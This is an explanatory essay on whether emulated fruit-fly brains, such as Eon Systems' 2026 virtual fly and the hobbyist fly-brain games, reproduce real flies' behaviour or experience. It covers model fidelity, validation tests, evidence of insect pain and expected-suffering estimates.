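So 16 of the 22, or 73%, at least leaned towards yes. The sample is tiny and came largely from the speakers at one conference and the organisers' own contacts, and many of these people have careers that depend on revival being possible. Fourteen respondents also picked emulation as the revival method likely to arrive first. In an earlier survey of cryonicists, which McKenzie and colleagues cite, only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. The question also combines whether the emulation would have experiences with whether it would be the same person, so somebody who thought it would have a rich inner life as a new person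 would have to answer no. Because the question allows brain-like hardware, it also avoids the disagreement over ordinary computers.

One respondent said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would stay enthusiastic, but that a faithful emulation of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to learn it was running on a computer, unless the sceptic had accepted the idea beforehand. This unhappiness would not be a distortion, because the original person would have felt the same on waking up inside a computer.

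## The virtual fruit fly of March 2026 and what behaviour can show

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats, while a display beside it shows activity in a model of a fly's brain. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, announced that Eon had uploaded a fly. If he was right, a computer already holds an animal whose feelings deserve concern. Whether he was right depends largely on how much of the fly's behaviour came from the model of its brain.

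### The brain model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had built the brain model before Eon gave it a body. It contains 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire connectome, all of the "leaky integrate-and-fire" type. These are the simple neurons that add up their inputs, leak and fire at a threshold, and two equations and an update rule describe their voltage:

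dv<sub>i</sub>/dt = (g<sub>i</sub> − (v<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>rest</sub>)) / T<sub>m</sub>

dg<sub>i</sub>/dt = −g<sub>i</sub> / τ

g<sub>i</sub> → g<sub>i</sub> + w<sub>ij</sub>, each time neuron j fires

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v<sub>i</sub> | Voltage of neuron i | Varies |
| g<sub>i</sub> | Input now reaching neuron i through its synapses | Varies |
| V<sub>rest</sub> | Voltage of a neuron with no input | −52 mV |
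| T<sub>m</sub> | Time the voltage takes to leak away | 20 ms |
| τ | Time the input takes to fade | 5 ms |
| w<sub>ij</sub> | Effect on neuron i of one spike from neuron j | ±A<sub>ij</sub> × W<sub>syn</sub> |
| A<sub>ij</sub> | Number of synapses from j to i | From the connectome |
| W<sub>syn</sub> | Strength of a single synapse | 0.275 mV |

A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV. The voltage then drops to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms, and the spike takes 1.8 ms to affect the neurons downstream.

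Suppose neuron j excites neuron i through 100 synapses. One spike raises g<sub>i</sub> by 27.5 mV, but this input fades so quickly that v<sub>i</sub> climbs by only about 4.3 mV before it starts to fall. The neuron needs 7 mV to fire, so about 160 synapses would have to be active at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

The connectome supplies synapse counts but doesn't show whether each synapse is excitatory or inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues inferred this using software that predicts which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. They treated acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. About 7% of the fly's neurons appear to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, and the model treats these as excitatory too.

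Shiu and colleagues took the remaining constants from earlier studies and adjusted only W<sub>syn</sub>. They set it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube through which a fly feeds.

### What the 91% measures

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) credits the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". A press report, Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI*, puts the accuracy of the earlier model, which had no body, at 95%. Both numbers match results in Shiu and colleagues' paper, but neither result measures how accurately a virtual fly behaves.

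Shiu and colleagues used the model to make 164 predictions that they could check against living flies, and 91% were right. A typical prediction was that a certain neuron would respond to water, or that switching it on would make the fly extend its proboscis. In some experiments, they engineered flies so that light turned the chosen neurons on or off, and then watched the proboscis. In others, they recorded the neurons' activity.

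Most of the 164 predictions came from one screen of 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and was wrong about four. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106, or 95%, which is probably the source of the press figure. But only 14 of the 106 types had any effect in living flies, so guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%. Unlike that strategy, the model identified 10 of the 14. Its accuracy on the predictions outside the screen was 84%.

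Some of the model's successes are more impressive than these percentages. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e helped to attract flies to salt. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, though unlike bitter-sensing neurons they couldn't suppress the response to strong sugar. Experiments on living flies showed the same pattern. Two groups of touch neurons in the antenna make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same neuron in the grooming circuit. Nobody could have worked out from these counts alone that only the first group would activate that neuron strongly, but the model predicted it and recordings confirmed it.

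One of the model's failures involves a type of neuron called Usnea, which has a strong effect on feeding in real flies but almost none in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. They suppressed a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, and the flies fed as if Usnea had been silenced. So whether a fly eats can depend on a signal that the model doesn't include.

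The results also depend on a few assumptions about the signs and strengths of synapses. Raising or lowering W<sub>syn</sub> by 30% reduced accuracy only to 88% or 85%. Treating glutamate as excitatory affected the results more, because bitter tastes then no longer suppressed feeding.

Shiu and colleagues ran a control that became important in the argument over Eon's fly. With the real connection weights, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. When they shuffled the weights, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The comparison is slightly biased towards the real network, because they had tuned W<sub>syn</sub> to get this response from it and describe no similar tuning for the shuffled ones. It is still good evidence that the weights matter.

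The 91% is the share of Shiu and colleagues' predictions that were correct. They used a brain model without a body to make predictions about particular neurons, most of them in the feeding circuit and the rest in the circuit for grooming the antennae. The figure doesn't cover walking, steering or finding food, which take up most of Eon's video.

### How Eon connected the brain to a body

Eon explained its method two days after Andregg's announcement. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the work an integration of existing models. The body is NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics engine calculates the forces on it. Brain and body take turns in a loop:

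1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Touching sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands. A neuron called oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, a group of antennal neurons starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
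4. Controllers in the body turn the commands into movements of the joints for the next 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

Apart from MN9, the neurons in step 3 are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the demonstration, a real fly's nerve cord uses about 15,000 neurons to turn these signals into coordinated steps. Eon's fly has no nerve cord. Its walking comes from controllers that engineers trained to imitate real flies, so the brain model influences when and in which direction the fly walks, but not how it moves its legs.

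The company compares this to driving, where anyone who knows the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a car's path without simulating the engine. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that someone watching the car learns very little about the engine.

Other parts of the loop are even less exact. Eon chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and admits that such choices can be somewhat arbitrary. It also warns that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. The fly's vision comes from a separate model, described in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024). Eon feeds this model's activity into the main brain model but calls it "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

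The map of the male fly published in September 2026 includes the nerve cord, so modellers no longer have to leave it out. Even so, Mineault describes building a working loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome as a research-grade problem.

### The missing parts and why they matter for feeling

Eon is open about what its fly lacks. The neurons don't have realistic shapes and have few of the electrical properties of real ones. The fly has only a few of a real fly's senses and behaviours. It largely lacks plasticity, learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger, fullness, arousal and readiness to mate or lay eggs. Andregg adds that it can't form long-term memories.

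How good something feels usually depends on what the animal needs. In living flies, hunger changes how sugar-sensing neurons respond, and thirst does the same for water-sensing neurons. Eon's fly is never hungry or full, so a drop of sugar has the same effect at its hundredth meal as at its first. If this fly feels anything when it eats, the feeling can't be relief from hunger.

The model also has few ways to make a feeling last. The slowest process in its equations, the leak of voltage, takes 20 milliseconds. Hormones and neuromodulators can alter a real brain for minutes or hours, but in the model a mood or an ache could persist only if neurons kept exciting one another in loops. When nothing stimulates the model, every neuron is silent. Because the model's connections never change, the virtual fly, unlike a real one, cannot learn to fear a smell that came before an injury.

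These gaps could make the virtual fly's experiences, if it has any, better or worse. It may lack whatever sustains a bad state in a real fly. It may also lack whatever ends one, so that a harmful pattern of activity, once started, would continue until the simulation stopped. A list of missing parts doesn't show which is more likely.

The connection to the body would hide distress as well as incompetence. Eon's software reads only a few neurons, so activity in the rest can affect what appears on screen only if it reaches one of those few. An injured fly might jerk, freeze or flee. If activity like that in its brain spread through the brain model, Eon's fly would probably keep walking smoothly, because its controllers produce only a normal walk and Eon has not connected the escape response to the body.

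### Whether uploading comes in degrees

Andregg called the result "a real uploaded animal". He said that nobody knows what its experience is, but that the company takes the possibility seriously and is working to give the fly a rich environment. He went further in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), saying that he and his colleagues think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste. But the fly's vision has little effect on its behaviour, so seeing is a poor example.

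The scientists and philosophers in The Verge's article were unconvinced. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said that the company had not explained the 91% figure and should have compared the fly's behaviour with real data using clearly defined measures. "Also, the fly does not fly," he added. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objected to the phrase "uploaded animal" because emulating a brain leaves out the rest of the animal. According to the article, Eon also combined data from several flies, so it is unclear which animal the company could have uploaded.

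The most damaging criticism is about the virtual body. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, argues that a body that can already walk will turn almost any signal into something that looks like behaviour. The foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) compares the result to a puppet and suggests that a random generator or another animal's brain could have produced a similar video. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes an even simpler replacement, a script that makes the fly groom if it is dusty, feed if it touches sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The same critique notes that NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of their virtual body doing a similar task without a connectome.

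Andregg replied that he doesn't see uploading as "a binary concept". He told The Verge that there are different levels and that Eon had never called its fly a perfect replica. But according to the critique, if any model with some real wiring counts as a partial upload, then Shiu and colleagues partly uploaded a fly in 2024, and almost everyone who builds models from connectomes has also made a partial upload.

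Andregg is right that success comes in degrees. Sandberg, who advises Eon, and Bostrom also set out degrees of success, but each of their criteria specifies what an emulation has to do. The virtual fly would rank low by these criteria. Criterion 4 requires the full range of a fly's behaviour, and the virtual fly shows far less. Even criterion 3 requires basic activity such as sleeping and waking, but this brain is silent unless something stimulates it. It also has none of the memories or other features that would make it a copy of one particular fly's mind.

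Philip Shiu, the company's head of engineering and first author of the 2024 paper, told The Transmitter for *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. These are much better descriptions. They leave open whether the fly feels anything, since a network could in principle have experiences without being a good copy of any animal. But if the fly isn't a full copy, we lose the main reason for crediting it with a fly's experiences in particular.

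### A worm's brain in a fly's body

The critics' claim that another animal's brain would have done as well was soon more than a thought experiment. Bingni Brunton's team at the University of Washington had started connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's body in December 2025. They posted their results about two weeks after Eon's announcement, and the journal *eLife* published a version with reviews in August 2026. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) presents the work as a warning about how to interpret models like Eon's.

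The sphinx's brain models all 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans*. Its neurons have graded levels of activity instead of spikes, because most of the worm's real neurons don't spike. As in the fly model, the number of synapses sets the strength of each connection and the neurotransmitter sets its sign. The body is a detailed model of a fly, with 42 motors in its six legs and 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and how those angles change.

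Brunton and colleagues fed the sensor readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They ignored what each neuron does in a worm, so a neuron that normally detects a chemical might receive the angle of a fly's knee. They did not train these connections or anything in the worm's brain.

The team connected the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs through an artificial neural network called a decoder, which was the only part that learned. The decoder compresses the activity of the motor neurons into 16 numbers and turns those into forces at the joints. The team trained it to make the legs follow the recorded movements of real walking flies. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward.

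The sphinx learned to walk with joint angles and leg coordination that closely resembled those of real flies, even though worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total. The simulated worm neurons were active in a regular cycle only because the moving legs kept sending them rhythmic signals. Brunton and colleagues conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity" and that their model is scientifically meaningless.

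The editors of *eLife* called the study valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but the reviewers had several reservations.

- Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but they did not try one. A reviewer asked them to replace the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled version or some other simple system.
- Walking is rhythmic, and so is a worm's wriggling. Two reviewers thought that the decoder might be using real rhythm-making circuits in the worm, in which case the model would not be entirely meaningless. One of them doubted that the method would work as well for a task like navigating by sight.
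- Copying a short stretch of behaviour may be an easy task. The study included no measure of how hard it was, and little analysis of whether the result would survive changes to the wiring or the settings.
- Eon had published no paper or code, so Brunton and colleagues had to choose their own task and methods and could not test the company's model directly.
- They knew from the start that their model was nonsense. One reviewer asked how anyone would have found out if the team had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly.

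Brunton and colleagues didn't test a random network, which weakens what they say about the worm's brain but not their main conclusion, that realistic walking doesn't require a realistic brain. One example is enough to show that, and a worm's brain with scrambled senses is a good one. The concern about rhythm does limit how widely the conclusion applies, because a behaviour that demands memory or a choice between conflicting goals might be much harder to produce with the wrong brain.

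The sphinx also differs from Eon's fly in that its decoder learned how to use the brain's output, whereas Eon says it set the links between neurons and commands by hand and used controllers trained to walk. The two models share a weakness, though, because the skill of walking lies outside the connectome in both.

A simple ratio shows how much a test of behaviour can reveal about a brain model:

P(behaviour, if the brain model is faithful) / P(behaviour, if it is not)

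The behaviour is strong evidence that the model is faithful if the ratio is large, and almost no evidence if it is close to 1. For the shuffled weights in Shiu and colleagues' control, the ratio was about 100 to 1, or somewhat less after allowing for the tuning. Nobody has measured it for Eon's fly. Srinivas Turaga, who helped develop the visual model that Eon used, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. If so, the ratio for walking is close to 1.

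The ratio needs careful measurement, because a random network can fail for uninteresting reasons, such as having too few connections. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes a stricter comparison for a model of the fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons. It compares the real connectome with a random network and with a rewired one in which every neuron keeps its original number of connections. All three have the same number of neurons, connections and neurons that connect to themselves, and each has its own decoder, trained in the same way. If the real connectome still did better, its wiring pattern would be the likely reason. Eon could run the same kind of test on its fly.

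### Comparing the activity inside

The Carboncopies Foundation wants to judge emulations instead by how closely their inner activity corresponds to that of the living animal. An emulation does well by this standard if its neurons fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as the animal's, both during a task and when the animal is doing nothing in particular. Reaching the banana faster would not count in its favour. The sphinx would fail immediately, because nothing in a fly corresponds to the worm's neurons.

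The fly's internal compass would make a good test of an emulation. A ring of neurons in the fly's brain tracks which way it is facing, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. An emulation should have the same moving patch, whether or not the patch affects its walking. Shiu and colleagues note that a similar model has already reproduced this activity. Lappalainen and colleagues compared internal activity more widely in their model of the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from the connectome and trained the model's 734 unknown values on a visual task. The model's activity then agreed with recordings from dozens of experiments.

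Such agreement isn't guaranteed, because a connectome does not always determine how a brain will behave. A single neuron that excites itself is enough to show why. Let x(t) be its activity, n the number of synapses it makes onto itself, and k the strength of each synapse, so that

x(t+1) = k n x(t)

The connectome gives n but not k, so the same wiring allows activity to die away, if kn is less than 1, or to grow at every step, if kn is greater than 1. But recording the neuron at two successive moments would be enough to work out k and predict its later activity.

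Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025) by comparing large networks with identical connections but different cell and synapse properties. The wiring alone often left many patterns of activity possible, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons could be enough to identify the right one, as *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* explains in a summary of this theory.

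This makes the foundation's standard look more achievable. Researchers cannot yet compare every neuron in an emulation with its living counterpart, because they can record so few of a fly's neurons at once. If the theory holds for real brains, recording the right neurons may be enough. The theory also counts against Andregg's suggestion that a few simple ingredients capture most of what matters. A review of the field, *Connectomes*, describes a simulation like Eon's as "a twin of the wiring", run in a single state under assumed rules.

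Older work on crustaceans raises a different difficulty. Crabs and lobsters have a small circuit in which three groups of neurons fire one after another, driving a steady rhythm in part of the stomach. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different synapse strengths and cell properties. Versions with very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. More recently, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* examined a set of simulated circuits that all produced the rhythm with similar timing. Seven of their 15 settings still varied across more than 94% of the permitted range.

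Two circuits with different settings can therefore have the same activity. This helps people who build emulations, because it suggests that healthy animals also differ in these settings, so a copy of a typical fly need not match an exact set of values. But a copy that matches a fly's activity neuron by neuron under normal conditions may still respond differently to heat, a drug or an injury, and a distorted experience would matter most in those conditions.

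Connectomes leave out neurons' own electrical properties, which may need to be set more precisely than the synapses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the crustacean rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to these properties. If other circuits are similar, a connectome gives the most information about the synapses, where errors do the least harm. In Shiu and colleagues' model, every neuron has the same electrical properties.

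Matching activity is weak evidence about experience unless its causes match too. If every neuron in a fly were recorded for a minute and the recording played back on a computer, the activity would match perfectly, but no simulated neuron would affect any other. By Chalmers's standard, the playback would lack the fly's organisation, so his argument would give no reason to think it felt anything.

Experimenters therefore need to disturb the emulation and the animal in the same way and compare the results. Shiu and colleagues did this by switching neurons on and off in both, and discovered that their model was wrong about Usnea. Such tests could also cover the missing internal states. If starving a living fly changes the activity of certain neurons, experimenters could look for the same change in an emulation that had gone without food. Eon's fly would fail this test because it does not emulate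 hunger. Tests for an emulated human could also use the person's own reports, though these raise further problems.

### The Brain Emulation Challenge and Eon's missing framework

There is no agreed set of tests for any of this. In 2025 the Carboncopies Foundation held a workshop on how to validate brain emulations, with Shiu and Janne Lappalainen among the participants, and it is now developing a Brain Emulation Challenge on the same subject. The documentation describes two levels, separate divisions and a set format for solutions. The foundation also provides tools that generate artificial versions of the data used to build emulations. One produces simulated microscope images, to which users can add noise, blur and tears in the tissue. Another simulates calcium imaging, a technique that makes neurons glow when they are active.

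With artificial data, researchers can check a reconstruction against the right answer, because they designed the simulated piece of brain and know every connection and setting in it. They can also disturb the original and the copy as often as they like and see whether the two still agree. Cutting up a real brain for the microscope rules out further experiments on it.

The drawback is that simulated tissue contains only what its designers chose to include. If they left out neuropeptides, a method could reconstruct the simulated circuit perfectly and still miss what Usnea does in a real fly. A good score would show that a method can recover the wiring and activity of a known system, but not that the system contained everything a fly needs to behave, or to feel, as flies do.

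In March 2026 Eon said that it was drafting its own framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, and that it expected to share it "in the medium-term future". No public version had appeared by early December, so Andregg's levels of uploading have no published definitions, and nobody outside the company can check which level the fly has reached.

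## The fruit-fly games of September 2026: could a simulated insect be hurt?

Eon's fly ran on one company's computers. Six months later, anyone with a gaming PC could run a model of a fly's nervous system at home. People built games around these models, and in some of the games the fly could come to harm.

The craze began after a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system was published on 3 September 2026. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) had already announced the wiring the previous October, and the finished data had been free to download since 8 June, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). But Google's post about the paper drew 16.8 million views and brought the map to programmers' attention.

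On 4 September, Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a simulated fly moving around the game Minecraft. He built it with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the video had millions of views within a day. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Andrei Apanasik had the fly playing the shooting game Doom by 7 September, and that others soon had it swinging at blocks in the rhythm game Beat Saber, trading bitcoin, parking a car and slicing doner kebab. Someone retired the fly to a virtual "fruit fly heaven". In another game, reportedly called Kick the Fly, players burn, shock and strike the insect.

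### How much of the play came from the connectome

Popular AI points out that a developer who connects a connectome to Doom has to choose which neurons receive information from the game and which control it. The connectome doesn't specify this, and the developer's choices can account for most of the apparent skill.

*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) gives the clearest account of the difficulties. It is a hobbyist's documentation of a model that takes input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. The model includes all 166,700 neurons and uses the same simple spiking rules as Shiu and colleagues' model. Its maker found that the visual signal died out after the second stage, and that the neurons that should have carried it further fired about once a second whatever the camera was pointed at. The first cells in a fly's visual system communicate through smooth changes in voltage, which a model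 whose neurons communicate only by spikes can't reproduce.

The maker solved this by calculating the motion in the image with ordinary software and feeding the result in further along, at the fly's motion detectors. From there, the wiring did some of the processing. For example, a looming object made the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump fire 132 times a second.

Other projects met the same obstacle. According to *Fly Rig Anatomy*, the Doom project DOOMFLY feeds a constant current into an early visual layer, but its developer reported that the biological outputs still stayed silent when the fly was shown the game. Fly64, which plays Super Mario 64, adds background current and noise to every neuron. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes its Mario repeatedly running into a wall. The Beat Saber fly looks much more skilful, but its author said it had overtrained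 on one song and couldn't play others. Mineault concludes that this fly makes little use of what it sees.

The page for *FlyJack*, in which a simulated fly plays blackjack, is the most candid of the makers' pages. The game uses the older female connectome and presents the cards as smells, because visual input didn't reach the central brain. The wiring and the spiking simulation are real, but each decision replays one of five simulations the developer ran in advance. The leg movements are scripted animations. The only part that learned anything about blackjack is a simple formula that turns the neurons' activity into a decision to hit or stick.

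Even the wiring varies between projects. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a Minecraft add-on that drops every connection with fewer than five synapses. That leaves about 6.3 million connections, a quarter of the 25.6 million in the webcam model. Most of the synapses remain because the discarded connections were weak, but nobody has shown that the fly can do without those connections.

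### The unease and Mineault's reply

Reddit users soon asked whether any of this was moral, and one suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, the technology writer Matt Webb (2026) expresses a milder concern, admitting to "moral queasiness" even though he thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient. He doesn't want the experiments to stop, and notes that scientists have bred and killed millions of real fruit flies, but the lack of respect bothers him. He asks what people will do with a cat's or a baby's wiring if they treat a fly's as a toy.

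Mineault's reply to people who were worried was blunt: "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He gave two kinds of technical reason. First, in most of the demonstrations whose source code he could find, the connectome doesn't carry a signal all the way from sensation to movement. Some developers train a flexible controller on top of it, and others adjust its connections until the network performs the task. In both cases, he said, the connectome is irrelevant. Second, the models lack the properties of synapses and cells that a connectome doesn't record.

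His first reason justifies ignoring what the fly appears to do on screen. If a trained controller plays the game, a fly that dodges bullets is no more likely to be afraid of them than any other character in Doom. But this reason doesn't support his flat denial, because the network could be in some state of its own while the controller played well without using it. The second reason is stronger because it concerns the network itself, but it needs a further premise, which Mineault doesn't supply, about which of the missing properties matter for feeling.

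The arguments on Reddit tended to treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether living flies feel anything. The second is whether, if they do, a model like this keeps whatever makes them feel.

### Do living flies feel anything?

Many kinds of animals pull away from harm, some by reflex alone. Nociception, the detection of damaging heat, pressure or chemicals, doesn't require experience. Researchers therefore look for responses that are hard to explain as reflexes.

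Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) tested whether bumblebees weigh harm against reward. They gave bees colour-marked feeders, some heated to 55 °C. When all the feeders held equally strong sugar solution, the bees avoided the hot ones. When the hot feeders held the sweeter solution, the bees put up with the heat more often. The bees used the colours to choose, so they were drawing on memory and not just reacting to the touch of heat.

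Thang Khuong and colleagues (2019) amputated one leg from each fruit fly they injured. After the wound healed, the flies tried to escape from warm surfaces that uninjured flies tolerated. The team traced this to the nerve cord, where the injury had weakened the inhibition that normally limits such responses. Chronic pain after nerve damage in people seems to involve a similar loss of inhibition.

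Other researchers have looked for something like emotion in insects. William Gibson and colleagues (2015), in David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, repeatedly passed a shadow over fruit flies in a closed arena. The flies ran and hopped more as more shadows passed. Feeding flies scattered, and took longer to return to the food after more shadows. This response built up and persisted, whereas a simple reflex would have ended with the stimulus. In honeybees, Melissa Bateson and colleagues (2011) found a kind of pessimism. They taught bees that one blend of odours meant sugar and another meant bitter quinine, then shook some of the bees for a minute to mimic an attack on the hive. The shaken bees were less likely to extend their mouthparts to an in-between blend that resembled the bitter one.

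Experimenters can also switch some of these motives on directly. In *Dopamine neurons that inform Drosophila olfactory memory have distinct, acute functions*, Claridge-Chang (2024) reports using light to activate dopamine neurons in living flies. The flies were attracted to the light or avoided it, depending on which neurons it activated. They also avoided light that silenced one group of neurons whose activation attracted them. The effect of activating a broad set of these neurons depended on glutamate and octopamine as well as dopamine.

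In a 2022 review, Gibbons, Jonathan Birch, Lars Chittka and others assessed several orders of insect against eight criteria for pain. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six, which the reviewers called strong evidence of pain.

There are also serious reasons to doubt that insects feel pain. Craig Eisemann and colleagues (1984) collected cases of insects that seemed indifferent to severe injuries, such as locusts that kept feeding while a mantis ate them and insects that put their full weight on a crushed foot. The bee and fly experiments weaken this argument but don't refute it, because an animal might feel some kinds of harm and not others. A stronger reason for doubt is Adrian Horridge's 1962 experiment, which showed that headless cockroaches could learn to hold up a leg to avoid a shock. Control animals that received the same shocks regardless of where their legs were didn't learn. So at least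 some learning about harm requires neither a brain nor experience.

Anderson thinks experiments can identify emotional states in flies, but he makes no claim about whether flies have conscious feelings. That seems the right way to read his results. Still, the bees' trade-offs and the flies' lingering agitation are the kind of evidence that persuades most people that mammals have feelings, and it would be inconsistent to give it no weight in insects. The chance that a living fly feels something is well above zero, though nobody can justify a precise figure.

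### Would the model keep whatever matters?

Many of the findings that make living flies plausible candidates depend on things the models leave out. Khuong's flies became sensitive because injury changed their nervous systems, which can't happen in a model with fixed connections. *Drosophila connectome* also notes that connectomes show only chemical synapses, not the direct electrical junctions between cells. The fly's escape jump relies heavily on one of these junctions.

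Gizmodo's *Google mapped a fruit fly's brain* reports that when the fly takes damage in Doom, the software stimulates two dopamine cells. In a living fly, activating the right dopamine neurons can cause avoidance. But Shiu and colleagues' rules, which several of these projects borrow, treat dopamine as simple excitation. The game stimulates cells labelled as dopamine neurons but leaves out most of the chemistry that gives them their effect.

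The effect of burning or striking a simulated fly therefore depends on the game's code. A game might only play an animation of a fly on fire, without changing anything in the network. It might stimulate the sensory neurons that respond to harmful heat, which is at least where the neural response to a real burn starts. Or it might stimulate dopamine cells directly, as in Doom. Players would see much the same thing in all three cases.

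The leading theories of consciousness disagree about which features matter, so it is worth checking the models against several of them.

| Theory | What experience requires | What the fly models have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback within the senses, so that later stages influence earlier ones | The wiring has feedback, but images die out early or enter partway along |
| Global workspace | Brief, selective sharing of information across the whole brain | Some widespread activity, with no sign that it carries selected information |
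| Higher-order theories | A representation of one's own mental states | Nobody has shown this even in living flies |
| Barron and Klein's account of insects | A unified model of the body moving through its surroundings | The relevant circuits, often without signals from a body |
| Unlimited associative learning | Open-ended learning about new combinations of events | Usually none, because the connections are fixed |
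| Integrated information | Dense physical feedback in the hardware | Almost none on an ordinary computer |
| Biological naturalism | A living system | None |

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein's account (2016) is the most favourable to the idea that insects have experience. They argue that the centre of an insect's brain does the same job as the vertebrate midbrain, combining the state of the body with the position of things around it, and that this is enough for a basic kind of experience. The male connectome includes those circuits. But according to *Fly Rig Anatomy*, DOOMFLY and Fly64 send the fly no signals about its own movements, so in those games the circuits would have very little information about the body. The webcam fly gets more, because its walking machine sends signals about its motion to the simulated organs of balance.

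The webcam fly also shows how badly a model's internal activity can go wrong. Almost any stimulus sets off a loop of about 410 cells in the areas for smell and memory, including the cells that a fly uses to learn which odours to avoid. These cells then fire 400 times a second, close to the fastest rate that Shiu and colleagues' settings allow, and keep the whole network active for as long as it runs. The maker says this happens because the simulated neurons never tire. The missing parts of Eon's fly raised the possibility of a state that starts and can't stop, and the webcam fly has one. Nobody knows whether it would feel like anything. If it did, the experience would be distorted, since a healthy fly's brain doesn't get stuck like this when it smells something, and no one looking at the walking machine would have reason to suspect it.

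On the evidence so far, these models reproduce much of a fly's anatomy but rather little of what its neurons do. Someone who thinks coarse wiring is enough for experience could still take seriously the possibility that the models have experiences, but according to most of the theories in the table, experience requires more than coarse wiring.

### Multiplying the two probabilities

Even a small chance of feeling might matter if enough copies are running. A simple calculation makes this concrete. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the probability that living flies feel anything, p<sub>2</sub> the probability that the model keeps whatever matters, assuming that living flies do feel, and N the number of copies run. The expected number of copies that feel something is then

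E = N × p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub>

N could easily be large. The wiring in the Minecraft add-on that Pinheiro describes compresses to about 23 megabytes. The webcam model runs at 1.46 times real speed on a mid-range graphics card, so one home computer could simulate about 35 hours of a fly's life in a day. But popularity doesn't always increase N. FlyJack only replays old runs, so a million people could play it without adding a new one.

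The figures below assume 100,000 runs. They are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured any of these quantities.

| | p<sub>2</sub> = 1 in 10 | p<sub>2</sub> = 1 in 1,000 | p<sub>2</sub> = 1 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p<sub>1</sub> = 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| p<sub>1</sub> = 0.3 | 3,000 | 30 | 0.03 |
| p<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 | 9,000 | 90 | 0.09 |

The answer changes by a factor of nine between a sceptic's view of living flies and a believer's, but by a factor of 100,000 across the columns, and reasonable people could hold views anywhere in that range. Decades more research on insect pain would narrow p<sub>1</sub> but leave most of the uncertainty.

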